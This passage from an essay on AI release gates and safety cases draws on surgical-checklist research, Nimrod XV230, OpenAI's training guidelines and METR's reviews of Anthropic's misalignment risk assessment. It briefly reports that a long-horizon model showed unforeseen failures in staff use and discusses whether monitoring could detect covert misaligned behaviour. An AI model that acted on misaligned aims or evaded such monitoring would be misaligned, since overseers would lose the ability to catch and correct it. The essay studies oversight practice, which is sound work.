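A record is also more useful if people aren't afraid of it. 250bpm argues that limiting blame is often sensible, and describes a 1991 collision at Los Angeles airport that killed 35 people. The controller, Robin Lee Wascher, had cleared a jet to land on a runway where another plane was waiting. She told her supervisor what she believed had happened, and nobody punished her. Her colleagues insisted that any of them could have made the same mistake, which pointed to faults in how the tower worked, such as broken radar and distracting extra duties. An engineer who expects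 to be fired for a bad threshold is unlikely to be as frank about choosing it.

But the pharmacy's log mostly records what the software did, with very little about people's reasoning. An investigator could use it to confirm that 190 correct answers were enough to pass, but not to learn why anyone considered ten wrong answers about medicines acceptable. Unless the company requires whoever sets the threshold to write down and sign a reason, the log may be most useful to the company's lawyers, who can use it to show that the model passed every test.

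Discussing patients who received vague letters refusing them coverage, Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* sets a higher standard: access to the relevant evidence, authority to intervene, a workable way to contest the outcome, and the capacity to correct the process behind it. A gate's log can supply the evidence, but the parents won't see it unless the pharmacy or a court hands it over.

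## The case for gates that call in human judgement

The third position is that a gate may stop a release on its own, but only a person should approve one. At the online pharmacy, a score of 189 out of 200 would stop the chatbot's release without a meeting. At 190, a pharmacist would read the ten failures, then approve or refuse the release and give reasons.

People who hold this view treat false blocks and false passes differently, because a false block usually delays the pharmacy by a few days, while a false pass can poison a child. Their rule lets the pharmacist add a stop but not remove one. This avoids part of the problem that researchers found in bail hearings, where most judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Poor judgement by the pharmacist mostly causes delay, but delay can also be harmful, since the new version may correct a dangerous fault in the old one.

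How much a human reviewer adds to an automated gate depends on whether the reviewer judges independently. Suppose the gate misses 10 per cent of dangerous versions, and a reviewer working alone would miss half. If their misses are independent, only 0.10 × 0.50, or 5 per cent, get past both. But if the reviewer treats the gate's pass as proof and signs, the review catches nothing and 10 per cent still get through.

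### A gate with three answers

An ordinary gate has to return a pass or a fail even when the results don't clearly support either. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes a third verdict, "inconclusive", for tests of AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps. A release gate can then deploy the agent after a pass, block it after a fail, and send it to manual review when the result is inconclusive.

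Let p be the version's real pass rate, which nobody can observe directly, and θ the threshold. A limited number of test runs gives a confidence interval from L to U, the range of values for p that fit the results reasonably well. The rule is then:

- deploy if L ≥ θ (the whole range reaches the threshold);
- block if U < θ (the whole range falls short);
- send to manual review if L < θ ≤ U (the threshold lies inside the range).

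Bhardwaj's preferred method, the Wilson interval, gives a 95 per cent range of about 91.0 to 97.3 per cent for the pharmacy's 190 acceptable replies out of 200. The gate's threshold of 95 per cent lies inside that range, so the version goes to a person. It would need 197 acceptable replies to deploy automatically and would be blocked at 183 or fewer. A version with 189 would also go to a person, whereas the old gate blocked at 189 and deployed at 190.

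AgentAssay also tests for regressions, counting a new version as worse if p(new) < p(base) − δ, where δ is the smallest drop the team cares about. Detecting a drop of ten percentage points takes about 100 runs per scenario, if the team accepts a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and a 10 per cent chance of missing a real drop. At $5 to $15 a run, checking 50 scenarios costs $25,000 to $75,000. One of Bhardwaj's remedies is to stop as soon as the results are clear enough, which cut the number of runs by 78 per cent in trials with five models. Without such savings, a team on a tight budget will run fewer tests, get wider ranges and send more versions to its reviewers.

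Reviewers can't tell by reasoning alone whether the real pass rate is above 95 per cent. Bhardwaj takes an inconclusive verdict to mean that the team needs more evidence, so a reviewer must be able to order more runs as well as read the failures. The three-way rule also falls short of the third position, because it deploys after a clear pass without requiring anyone to read the failures. A version could score 197 out of 200 and be deployed even if all three failures were overdoses for infants.

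### Claims, arguments and evidence

In a safety case, the developer makes a claim about safety in a particular use, offers evidence, and explains why the evidence supports the claim. This gives the reviewer an argument to challenge. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), British nuclear regulation formally introduced the idea in 1965, and it has since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings.

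The pharmacy might claim that its chatbot is acceptably safe for adults asking about their own medicines. It could argue that the chatbot answers only from approved leaflets and refuses to give doses for children. As evidence, the pharmacy would supply test results and a record of how it built the refusals.

A reviewer can then ask whether the claim covers the people who will use the chatbot, whether the claim would follow from the evidence if all the evidence were true, and whether the evidence is true. Suppose the chatbot refused every test question that mentioned a child. The argument would still fail if a parent typed "how much for 30 pounds?", because it depends on the chatbot knowing when a question is about a child.

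Feakins and colleagues criticise a published AI example that places evidence directly beneath the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack. The example gives no argument connecting the two, so a reader can't tell why attackers would fail just because the testers did.

The developer first has to decide what the safety case covers. Long (2026) explains in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that engineers draw a boundary around the parts of the world they count as the system and state the conditions in which they expect it to work. If the boundary is too narrow, some risks are never addressed, and if it is too wide, the engineers have to account for things they can't control.

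Feakins and colleagues mainly object that AI developers write the safety case too late. These developers finish a model, test it, and argue that it is safe because the tests found no problems. In aerospace, testing is only one part of the argument, which also rests on decisions that engineers made throughout development to reduce the chance of harm.

### What OpenAI asks for

OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines move the safety argument earlier, to before a training run starts or continues. Full safety cases are still an aspiration, and OpenAI concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

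The procedure is specific, though it is described as an "aspiration". As 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news article on the guidelines, someone other than the safety case's author looks for flaws in the case, estimates the risk separately, and writes a dissent report. The training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the training run. If nobody acknowledges a priority alarm in time, the run pauses automatically. The senior leader in charge of a run is accountable for its safety case, and this counts in performance reviews.

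This is close to the third position. The software or any one reviewer can stop the run, but none of them can approve it alone. It is stricter than OpenAI's Preparedness process, in which the chief executive can accept the remaining risk. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them.

The safety reviews that OpenAI described in November extend the idea to staff use and public release. An earlier episode shows why staff use should have its own review stage. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a small group of employees, using a model trained for long tasks, saw new kinds of failure that the pre-deployment evaluations had missed. The company paused access and built new evaluations based on those failures.

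People at OpenAI have sometimes held models back, too. Zico Kolter, who chairs the board's safety committee, testified in court that the committee had twice formally requested a delay, as quoted by the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026).

### The Nimrod and its safety case

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer who investigated for the British government, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had most probably escaped into a compartment beside a wing and ignited on an exposed part of a hot-air duct. This danger had been built into the aircraft for decades.

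The Nimrod had a safety case, drawn up between 2001 and 2005, that should have identified the aircraft's key dangers. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, did most of the work, a Ministry of Defence project team managed it, and QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave wrote that the safety case missed those dangers and was "riddled with errors". In his account, those involved assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for some 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork to complete.

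BAE Systems handed over its work with about 40 per cent of the hazards still open and another 30 per cent unclassified, but gave the ministry the impression that the job was done. The project team then rated the outstanding risks on an inadequate basis. QinetiQ supported the work without checking it properly.

This is the most serious objection to the third position, because the Nimrod had nearly everything that position requires: a written argument, a customer with the authority to refuse it, and an outside adviser. The people involved stopped thinking even though they had no automated score to rely on, and the written argument then made the aircraft look safer than it was.

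Haddon-Cave wanted to keep such documents but make them short, easy to understand and written in-house, with effort in proportion to the risk. He also wanted a strong, independent airworthiness authority, which the ministry set up in 2010. He proposed renaming the documents "risk cases" so that writers would start from what could go wrong. Feakins and colleagues note that the ministry later considered risk cases and rejected them.

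In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued that asking people to show that a system is safe invites confirmation bias, even when they work carefully. They look for evidence that supports the conclusion and discount the rest, and engineers can nearly always find some evidence that a system is safe. She recommends that they try to show that it is unsafe, as traditional hazard analysis does.

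Defenders reply that a good safety case already includes that search. Feakins and colleagues call a case "paper safety" when it merely confirms what its writers already believed, and they treat this as the result of doing the job badly. A proper safety case develops from a search for hazards that starts with the design and continues until the system is retired.

That is a fair description of good practice, but defenders can too easily explain away any failed safety case by saying that somebody did it badly. The Nimrod's safety case came from established firms working for an experienced customer. Defenders need a way to recognise paper safety before the accident. OpenAI's dissent report is a sensible attempt, since it gives somebody the job that Leveson wants done. It will work less well if the dissenter's promotion depends on the people who want the run to go ahead.

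Engineers understood how fuel ignites on hot metal in the Nimrod's case, but Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that an AI model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. In Westover's view, reviewers would have to fall back on unprincipled judgement under heavy pressure to continue, and companies would carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval".

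### Outside reviewers at Anthropic

Some recent reviews by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, illustrate what outside judgement can do. Anthropic had set out its own assessment much like a safety case. Its *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight numbered claims about misalignment, meaning a model acting on aims its developers didn't intend. The first is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and the seventh is that the company has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in February.

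Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low. They based this mainly on the models not yet being capable enough, rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training working. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. A "low" rating is weak evidence if the method would probably have produced it either way. The reviewers' main reason for expecting low risk will also weaken as the models improve.

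The reviewers had read an internal version of the report. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but Jurkovic and colleagues say that it redacted nothing and that their conclusions didn't change. They also describe the review as fairly light and based only on Anthropic's document.

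Their verdict fits a pattern. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The reviewers found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a "no". They would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion on its evidence alone, and accepted it only because of evidence that appeared later. In November, with much wider access, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but judged it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

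Three times, the reviewers accepted the conclusion but faulted the reasoning or the evidence. An automated gate couldn't have done this. It is good evidence that outsiders can spot a weak argument, but not that they can stop a release. The October review appeared three months after the last day that Anthropic's report covered, and nobody needed METR's approval to keep using the models.

Reading a company's documents also has limits, because the safeguards they describe may not be running. The Next Web reports that Anthropic disclosed that its filters against biological weapons, first deployed in May 2025, did not run on contractors' chats until April 2026. The gap covered about 133 million chats.

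In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) considers companies' safety claims too imprecise to verify. Cotra, who works at METR, wants outside reviewers to investigate and publish as much of the evidence as they can, so that other scientists can judge the reviewers too. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR and three other organisations would start assessing its models from inside the company.

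### Automating the safety case

This reviewing is slow, and some teams release new versions weekly or even daily. Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* therefore proposes having software build the safety case. Each test produces a small record of the property it measured, the result, the conditions, and where to find the evidence. As developers combine data, models and tools into a product, fixed rules combine the records. A policy then returns Go or NoGo, replacing human approval and what Zhao calls "the manual review board".

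The records would help a reviewer because they tie each result to the exact version tested, so an old result can't be used unnoticed to support a new model. But the rules for combining the records involve the same kind of judgement as the pharmacy's 95 per cent. In one example, two models with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6 vote on an answer, and the pair gets the lower score, 0.6. Using the lower score is cautious only if combining the models creates no new weakness, and Zhao's paper begins with the point that risks often emerge from interactions between components.

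In another example, a chatbot that looks up documents counts as "truthful" if its data is certified and its search tool finds the right documents more than 90 per cent of the time. Neither check covers what the chatbot says, so it could find the correct medicine leaflet and still misstate the dose.

If Zhao's system could approve releases, it would be the original gate with more inputs and more places where a bad assumption could go unnoticed. Replacing the human reviewer with a model wouldn't obviously help, although Anthropic's August report already includes a review of its risk assessment by Claude, the company's own model. It would be better to let Zhao's system issue a NoGo by itself but send every Go to a person, with the records attached.

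## Whether checklists improve patients' outcomes

Supporters of safety gates and many of their critics assume that a required check can reduce harm if people take it seriously. Hospitals are a better place to test this than AI companies because surgeons perform similar operations thousands of times a year and deaths are recorded.

Much of the research concerns the Surgical Safety Checklist, which the World Health Organization (WHO) introduced in 2008. It has 19 items, and the surgical team goes through them aloud at three points in an operation.

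### The three pauses

The "sign in" comes before the anaesthetic. At least a nurse and an anaesthetist confirm that the patient has consented and has verified their identity, the operation and the part of the body to be operated on. They check that the pulse oximeter, a clip that measures oxygen in the blood, is on the patient and working. They also go over allergies, possible breathing problems and the risk of heavy bleeding.

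At the "time out", just before the first incision, everybody in the room gives their name and role, and the team confirms again who the patient is and what the operation is. The surgeon describes any critical or unexpected steps, and the anaesthetist and nurses raise their own concerns. The team also checks that the patient has had antibiotics within the past hour, if the operation calls for them. At the "sign out", before the patient leaves the theatre, a nurse confirms that the counts of needles, sponges and instruments are complete and that any specimen has the right label. The team then discusses what the patient will need during recovery.

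Antibiotics given at the right time help prevent wound infections even if the team doesn't get along. Introductions and briefings help only if they lead someone to speak up or listen. An automated gate has no equivalent of these conversations.

### Eight hospitals

The study that made the checklist famous, *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, including Gawande, 2009), came out within a year. It compared patients before and after eight hospitals adopted the checklist. The hospitals were in Toronto, New Delhi, Amman, Auckland, Manila, London, Seattle and Ifakara, Tanzania. The patients were aged 16 or over and were having any surgery except heart surgery.

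The share of patients who died in hospital within 30 days of their operation fell from 1.5 per cent of 3,733 before the change to 0.8 per cent of 3,955 afterwards (P = 0.003, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference). The share with any major complication, including death, fell from 11.0 to 7.0 per cent (P < 0.001). That is about 40 fewer patients with a major complication per 1,000, including about seven fewer deaths.

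Besides the checklist, each hospital had a local project leader and the backing of its administrators. The researchers told that leader where the hospital had fallen short during the first phase, and they visited every site. Three hospitals began giving antibiotics in the operating theatre instead of on the ward, where delays were common.

At one of the poorer hospitals, the programme could have worked by improving the use of antibiotics. The share of patients who got them properly rose from 29.8 to 96.2 per cent, and wound infections fell from 20.5 to 3.6 per cent. The results at a hospital in one of the rich countries are harder to explain. Complications fell from 11.6 to 7.0 per cent, although teams completed all six of the safety steps that the researchers tracked for about 94 per cent of patients both before and after the programme began. Team briefings may explain the fall, since the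 hospital had not held formal ones before and the researchers could not measure how well teams carried them out. Alternatively, something unrelated to the checklist may have improved, in which case the same could have happened at other hospitals.

A before-and-after comparison can't show whether the checklist or something else caused the improvement. Surgery tends to get safer over time anyway (a secular trend), which can make any new measure look more effective than it is. Haynes and colleagues kept the study under a year to limit this, and they argue that ordinary progress would not cut complications by a third so quickly. Staff may also have worked more carefully because they knew they were being studied (the Hawthorne effect). The results were much the same whether or not a data collector was in the operating theatre, but the hospitals knew about the study either way.

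### Ontario

Britain's National Health Service started a national checklist programme within weeks of the paper. From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to publish how often they used a checklist. This allowed Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues to study what happens when nearly all hospitals in a province adopt one, whether or not they are keen to use it (*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, 2014).

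"Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada" compared 109,341 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before they adopted checklists with 106,370 in the three months after. After adjustment for differences between patients, the risk of death was 0.71 per cent before adoption (95 per cent confidence interval 0.66 to 0.76) and 0.65 per cent after (0.60 to 0.70). The risk of complications changed little, from 3.86 per cent (3.76 to 3.96) to 3.82 per cent (3.71 to 3.92).

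Neither change was statistically significant, but that does not show that the checklist did nothing. For deaths, the odds ratio (the odds of death with the checklist divided by the odds without it) was 0.91, with an interval from 0.80 to 1.03. The Ontario data are therefore consistent with anything from a 20 per cent reduction in the odds of death to a 3 per cent increase. They rule out the near-halving that Haynes and colleagues reported, at least for Ontario. But if the small fall was real, and due to the checklist, it amounted to about six fewer deaths per 10,000 operations, or some 60 in a single quarter, a benefit that many ministries would gladly pay for.

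Of the 101 hospitals, six had significantly fewer complications after introducing the checklist and three had significantly more. About five would be expected to show a significant change by chance. Any of the six could have published a convincing success story, and the three would have been less likely to publish their results. Urbach and colleagues suspect that this kind of selection has made the published evidence for checklists look stronger than it is.

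### Why Ontario saw less

A general trend toward safer surgery can't easily explain Ontario's disappointing result, because the province's figures should then have improved even if the checklist had no effect.

Ontario's patients were at lower risk to begin with. Six in ten went home the same day, and one operation in five was on an eye, so there were fewer deaths for the checklist to prevent. That explains why the absolute gain was small, but not why the relative gain was small too. Among emergency patients, who were at much higher risk, deaths fell from 4.51 to 4.12 per cent. This relative fall of about 9 per cent was much the same as for everyone else, and again not significant.

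Training is a more promising explanation. Nearly all the Ontario hospitals ran some educational programme, but the ministry did not require formal team training or a standard way of introducing the checklist. More than a third of the hospitals started in April 2010, just before the reporting deadline. Urbach and colleagues point out that other studies that found large benefits had either trained teams extensively or used a much longer set of checklists, covering care from before surgery until the patient went home.

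Ontario's second period began three months after adoption, whereas Haynes and colleagues started counting in the first week, so a lack of a few months' practice does not seem to explain Ontario's weaker result. A deeper change in how people work might take years. Cardiovascular Business' *Hospitals using surgical safety checklists have 22 percent lower 30-day mortality rates* reports that South Carolina hospitals that completed a voluntary, team-based programme by the end of 2013 had a 22 per cent lower death rate than those that did not, after adjustment for risk. But hospitals able to finish a voluntary programme are probably better run in other ways.

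The remaining possibility is that teams did not really use the checklist. Ontario's hospitals reported 92 per cent compliance in the first quarter of public reporting and at least 98 per cent after that. The hospitals collected these figures themselves, typically by having an operating-room nurse record whether the team had completed the list. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely* quoted Lucian Leape, a Harvard patient-safety expert who wrote the editorial accompanying the study. At a Dutch hospital where the checklist was also mandatory, teams completed it for only 39 per cent of operations.

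If teams rarely used the checklist in practice and the original study somewhat exaggerated its benefit, that would explain most of the gap. The Ontario results can't show whether the checklist fails when teams use it properly, but they do show what a government can expect from a mandate backed by self-reporting. A regulator that required AI companies to have safety gates and accepted the companies' word that the gates were working could expect something similar.

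### Leaving the order to chance

In 2014, Urbach and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet shown the checklist to work in a randomised trial. Two trials appeared the following year.

The larger was a stepped-wedge trial in Norway, which Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues reported in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*. In this design, every group starts without the checklist and the researchers switch the groups over one at a time in random order, so the groups still waiting serve as a comparison. The groups were five surgical specialties at two hospitals, and they switched at intervals of three to four weeks.

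The paper's headline result is that complications fell from 19.9 to 11.5 per cent. The second figure covers only the 2,263 operations in which the team completed all three parts of the checklist. It excludes 820 in which the team skipped some or all of them, which undoes part of the benefit of randomising because teams did not skip the checklist at random. With every operation included, complications fell from 19.9 per cent of 2,212 operations to 12.4 per cent of 3,083. The difference is 7.5 percentage points (confidence interval 5.5 to 9.5), or about one complication prevented for every 13 operations with the checklist.

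That is still a large effect in a rich country with a well-funded health service. The staff who recorded the complications did not know what the researchers were measuring. The average hospital stay also fell, from 7.8 to 7.0 days, for patients whose operations had a full checklist.

The effect on deaths is much less certain. The overall death rate fell from 1.6 to 1.0 per cent, a difference of about half a percentage point, with an interval from a 0.2-point rise to a 1.3-point fall. Nearly all the improvement was at the smaller hospital, where the rate fell from 1.9 to 0.2 per cent. At the larger one it fell from 1.4 to 1.3 per cent.

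In the Norwegian trial, orthopaedic patients made up 33 per cent of the operations without the checklist and 55 per cent of those with a full one. They have far fewer complications than heart patients, so this difference could have exaggerated the checklist's benefit, but the estimate barely changed when Haugen and colleagues adjusted for specialty, urgency and the patients' health. A bigger problem is that the trial randomised only five specialties, by the order in which they introduced the checklist. The analysis treats thousands of operations as independent, although patients in one specialty share surgeons, wards and routines, so the published intervals are probably too narrow.

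The pattern of complications is also odd. Timely antibiotics most directly prevent wound infections, yet these fell only from 2.2 to 1.5 per cent, which could be chance. Urinary infections halved, from 2.8 to 1.4 per cent, although no item on the WHO checklist deals with them. Better teamwork might protect patients in ways the checklist doesn't specify. However, in a separate evaluation, the same researchers found no improvement in the hospitals' safety culture, though staff felt better able to handle complex situations.

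The second trial, *Implementation of a Surgical Safety Checklist and Postoperative Outcomes* (Chaudhary, Varma and colleagues, 2015), randomised 700 individual patients at a hospital in Delhi. The hospital's own account, in India Bureaucracy's *Sir Ganga Ram Hospital Doctors Team Conduct First Randomized Controlled Study*, gives a death rate of 5.7 per cent with a modified version of the WHO checklist and 10 per cent without it. If the two groups were equal in size, about 20 patients died with the checklist and 35 without it. A rough calculation on that assumption puts the reduction in the death rate anywhere between almost nothing and 8 percentage points.

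Randomising patients one by one avoids the Norwegian problem of having only five groups, but a team that uses the checklist with one patient in the morning will still remember some of it when treating a patient without it in the afternoon. Haynes and colleagues had decided against randomising operating rooms for this reason. Remembering the checklist in this way would make it look less useful than it is, so it can't explain a benefit. But the surgical teams knew which patients were getting the checklist, and may have taken more care with them in other ways.

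An AI company could copy the Norwegian design fairly easily. If it plans to introduce a new gate across a dozen product teams, it can draw lots for the order in which they adopt it and count the serious faults users report before and after each team switches. This would give the company better evidence about its own gate than the hospital studies can.

### Unfinished checklists

Several studies report that checklists help mainly when the team completes the whole checklist. AHRQ PSNet's *Implementation of a surgical safety checklist and postoperative outcomes* reports that in India, patients with a complete checklist had fewer complications than patients with an incomplete one. This is the finding most likely to mislead, although it encourages people who believe in checklists because it suggests that the disappointing results come from not using them properly.

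The best-known example is the Dutch hospital with the 39 per cent completion rate, where van Klei, Hoff and colleagues examined the records of 25,513 adult surgical patients in a study published in 2012. Deaths fell from 3.13 to 2.85 per cent after the hospital introduced the checklist. Chance could explain that fall, but it became statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for differences between the patients (odds ratio 0.85, interval 0.73 to 0.98). They then grouped the patients treated after the change by how much of the checklist the team had completed. Compared with patients before the change, the odds ratio for death was 0.44 (0.28 to 0.70) with a full checklist, 1.09 (0.78 to 1.52) with a partial one and 1.16 (0.86 to 1.56) with none.

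Completed checklists were associated with less than half the odds of death, and partly completed ones with no benefit, but these results may partly reflect how ill the patients were. Fox News' *Study: surgery checklist works but benefits vary* reports the researchers' observation that critically ill patients who needed emergency surgery were less likely to have a completed checklist. The surgical team may well skip steps such as introductions when a patient is bleeding to death.

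An invented example shows how far this could go. Suppose a hospital performs 8,000 planned operations, in which 1 per cent of patients die, and 2,000 emergency operations, in which 10 per cent die. The checklist has no effect whatever. Teams complete it for 90 per cent of the planned operations and 30 per cent of the emergencies. The results would be:

| | Planned operations | Emergencies | Deaths | Death rate |
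|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist complete | 7,200 | 600 | 72 + 60 = 132 | 1.7% |
| Checklist incomplete | 800 | 1,400 | 8 + 140 = 148 | 6.7% |

Patients with an incomplete checklist could die four times as often even if the checklist had no effect, because more of their operations were emergencies. A researcher who knows which operations were emergencies can correct for this by comparing them only with other emergencies. Van Klei and colleagues adjusted in a similar way for each patient's characteristics, other illnesses and type of surgery. Urbach and colleagues quote odds ratios from the same hospital that suggest a larger benefit, 0.23 for a full checklist and 1.57 for none, but these are probably the figures before adjustment. If so, recorded differences between patients explained a good part of the apparent benefit. Unrecorded differences, such as how ill a patient looked on arrival,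 may explain some of the rest.

Even perfect records of the patient's condition before surgery would not entirely solve the problem, because the last part of the checklist, the sign out, is done at the end of the operation. If a patient's heart stops during surgery, the team may rush them to intensive care without doing the sign out. The bad outcome then causes the incomplete checklist, but the records show only that the two occurred together.

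Another cohort, of 6,714 patients at five hospitals, had a similar gap, with complications in 11.2 per cent of patients whose checklist was completed and 16.9 per cent of the rest. Teams started the checklist for nearly everyone but finished it for only 62 per cent. Unlike in the Dutch study, completion made no difference to deaths. The completeness studies show how unevenly hospitals use the checklist, but they are weak evidence that finishing it saves lives.

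Comparing AI releases that went through every safety test with releases that skipped some can mislead in the same way. Teams are most likely to skip tests when they are rushing to repair something already going wrong. Those releases would probably cause more trouble even with full testing, so the comparison would make the gate look more effective than it is.

### Better care, but no fewer deaths

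Outside surgery, two very large randomised trials have tested checklists as part of a wider programme. Staff changed some of what they did in both trials, but the main outcome did not improve in either.

*Effect of a Quality Improvement Intervention With Daily Round Checklists* (Cavalcanti, Bozza and Machado, 2016) reports CHECKLIST-ICU, a trial in 118 Brazilian intensive care units. Half the units used a checklist on their daily ward rounds and set goals for each patient, and someone prompted the doctors to follow up on 11 aspects of care. The other half continued their usual care. Among the 6,761 patients in the randomised phase, 32.9 per cent died in the checklist units and 34.8 per cent in the others. This small advantage disappeared after adjustment for how ill the patients were and how the units had performed before the trial (odds ratio 1.02, confidence interval 0.82 to 1.26). The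 interval is compatible with either a moderate benefit or a moderate harm.

Staff in the checklist units did better on six of 20 secondary measures. For example, they more often avoided heavy sedation and rated their teamwork more highly. Rates of pneumonia, urinary infection and bloodstream infection did not differ. With 20 measures, one would be expected to look significant by chance, and after the researchers corrected for this, only the improvement in the use of urinary catheters remained significant. Cavalcanti told ICU Management & Practice, in *Study: Brazil QI Intervention Did Not Reduce Mortality*, that the programme had changed care too modestly to affect deaths, and that there was also uncertainty about most of the practices on the list. The Michigan intensive-care programme targeted only one type of infection.

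The other trial, BetterBirth, tested the WHO's Safe Childbirth Checklist in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh. Semrau, Hirschhorn and colleagues (2017), again including Gawande, matched 120 health facilities in pairs and randomly assigned one facility in each pair to receive eight months of coaching in how to use the checklist (*Outcomes of a Coaching-Based WHO Safe Childbirth Checklist Program in India*). With more than 300,000 women and newborns, the trial is one of the largest studies ever conducted in the field, according to Harvard University's *Checklist and coaching program in India markedly improved childbirth care*.

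*Outcomes of a coaching-based WHO Safe Childbirth Checklist program in India* (2017), Patient Safety Learning's summary of the results, reports that coaching led birth attendants to follow more of the essential practices. Deaths of mothers and babies, and serious illness among mothers, did not differ significantly between the coached facilities and the comparison group.

Barnhart, Spiegelman and colleagues found in *Coaching Intensity, Adherence to Essential Birth Practices, and Health Outcomes* that, within the trial, more frequent coaching was associated with better adherence but not with better health. The amount of coaching each facility received was not random, so this evidence is weaker than the main result, but it supports the same conclusion.

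This result is harder to explain away than Ontario's, where defenders of checklists could say that teams had ticked the boxes without doing the work. In Uttar Pradesh the attendants did more of the work, and that was not enough to improve outcomes. A checklist can remind an attendant to wash their hands or take a mother's blood pressure, but perhaps too many of the deaths depended on things it can't provide, such as blood for a transfusion or a surgeon for an emergency caesarean.

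BetterBirth may be the most relevant trial for safety gates. If the online pharmacy's pass rate rises from 95 to 98 per cent, the pharmacy knows about as much as the BetterBirth researchers did after seeing attendants follow the checklist but before counting the deaths.

### Adding the studies together

Early reviews of the surgical checklist relied mostly on before-and-after studies. Urbach and colleagues cite a pooled estimate from three of these, in which the risk of death with a checklist was 0.57 times the risk without (interval 0.42 to 0.76). Pooling narrows the interval but doesn't correct a flaw that all three studies share. Treadwell, Lucas and Tsou (2013) searched more widely for evidence on several surgical checklists, but their search ended in October 2012, before either randomised trial had reported.

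A 2016 review of 25 studies was titled *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*. A later analysis pooled 11 studies with 453,292 patients and found lower odds of death (odds ratio 0.75, interval 0.62 to 0.92) and complications (0.73, interval 0.61 to 0.88) among patients who had the checklist. Results varied between studies by far more than chance would produce, so the average may not describe any particular hospital well.

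One of those 11 studies was a new international cohort of about 45,000 patients, nine in ten of whom had the checklist. Their odds of dying were about half those of the other patients (0.49, interval 0.32 to 0.77), but their odds of complications were no lower (1.02, interval 0.88 to 1.19). If the checklist saves lives by preventing complications, both odds should have been lower. The researchers accepted that hospitals that routinely use the checklist may give better care in general. Such a hospital might have as many complications but treat them sooner.

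The studies don't establish that checklists help most in poorer countries, as many people expect because basic steps go undone more often there. In the original eight hospitals, deaths fell from 2.1 to 1.0 per cent in the four poorer ones (P = 0.006) and from 0.9 to 0.6 per cent in the four richer ones (P = 0.18). Only the first fall was significant, but the richer hospitals had fewer deaths to count, so this doesn't establish that the two groups differ. Complications fell significantly in both groups. Later results don't consistently track wealth either. Complications fell sharply in Norway but not in Ontario, although both are rich. The Delhi trial and BetterBirth both took place in India, but only the Delhi trial found a benefit.

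The surgical checklist probably reduces complications when a hospital prepares its staff and they use it, and the main evidence for this is the Norwegian trial. The evidence that it reduces deaths is weaker. It consists of one modest trial in Delhi, a Norwegian result that chance could explain, and observational studies in which the checklist may have been completed more fully at better hospitals and for healthier patients. Most of the surgical studies, including Ontario's, are consistent with a reduction of 10 or 20 per cent in the odds of death, but also with a smaller one. None of the surgical studies compared hospitals that had the checklist and training with hospitals that had only the same training, so it is unknown how much of any benefit comes from the checklist itself.

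## Whether people keep paying attention once a check is routine

Most hospitals know how their teams use the surgical checklist only from a record that a team member fills in. A tick beside "antibiotics" may mean that the surgeon and the anaesthetist discussed whether the patient needed them, or only that a nurse clicked a box. Routinization happens when people stop thinking about a check and just complete it, and the record doesn't show this change because the ticks look the same.

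### Ticks compared with video

At Copenhagen University Hospital, a system called the OR Black Box records video and sound in the operating theatre. *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* (Møller, Sørensen and colleagues, 2025) used these recordings to compare what teams did in 45 gynaecological operations with what nurses entered in the patients' electronic records. Teams completed an average of 89 per cent of the hospital's 28 checklist items according to the records, but 47 per cent according to the video.

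| Checklist item | Operations (of 45) in which the team said it at the right time | Operations (of 45) in which the nurse ticked it |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's identity (sign in) | 45 | 39 |
| Whether antibiotics are needed | 5 | 31 |
| Pulse oximeter working | 1 | 36 |
| Team members introduce themselves | 3 | 43 |
| Needles, instruments and sponges counted | 15 | 42 |

These figures make the teams look more careless than they were. Møller and colleagues recorded an item as done only if somebody said it aloud at the right stage, and staff checked the pulse oximeter without announcing it. Staff also counted the instruments and sponges aloud in every operation, but often more than ten minutes before the surgeon began closing the wound. A silent oximeter check probably protects the patient about as well as a spoken one. But introductions have to be spoken, and teams made them in three operations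 while nurses ticked the item in 43.

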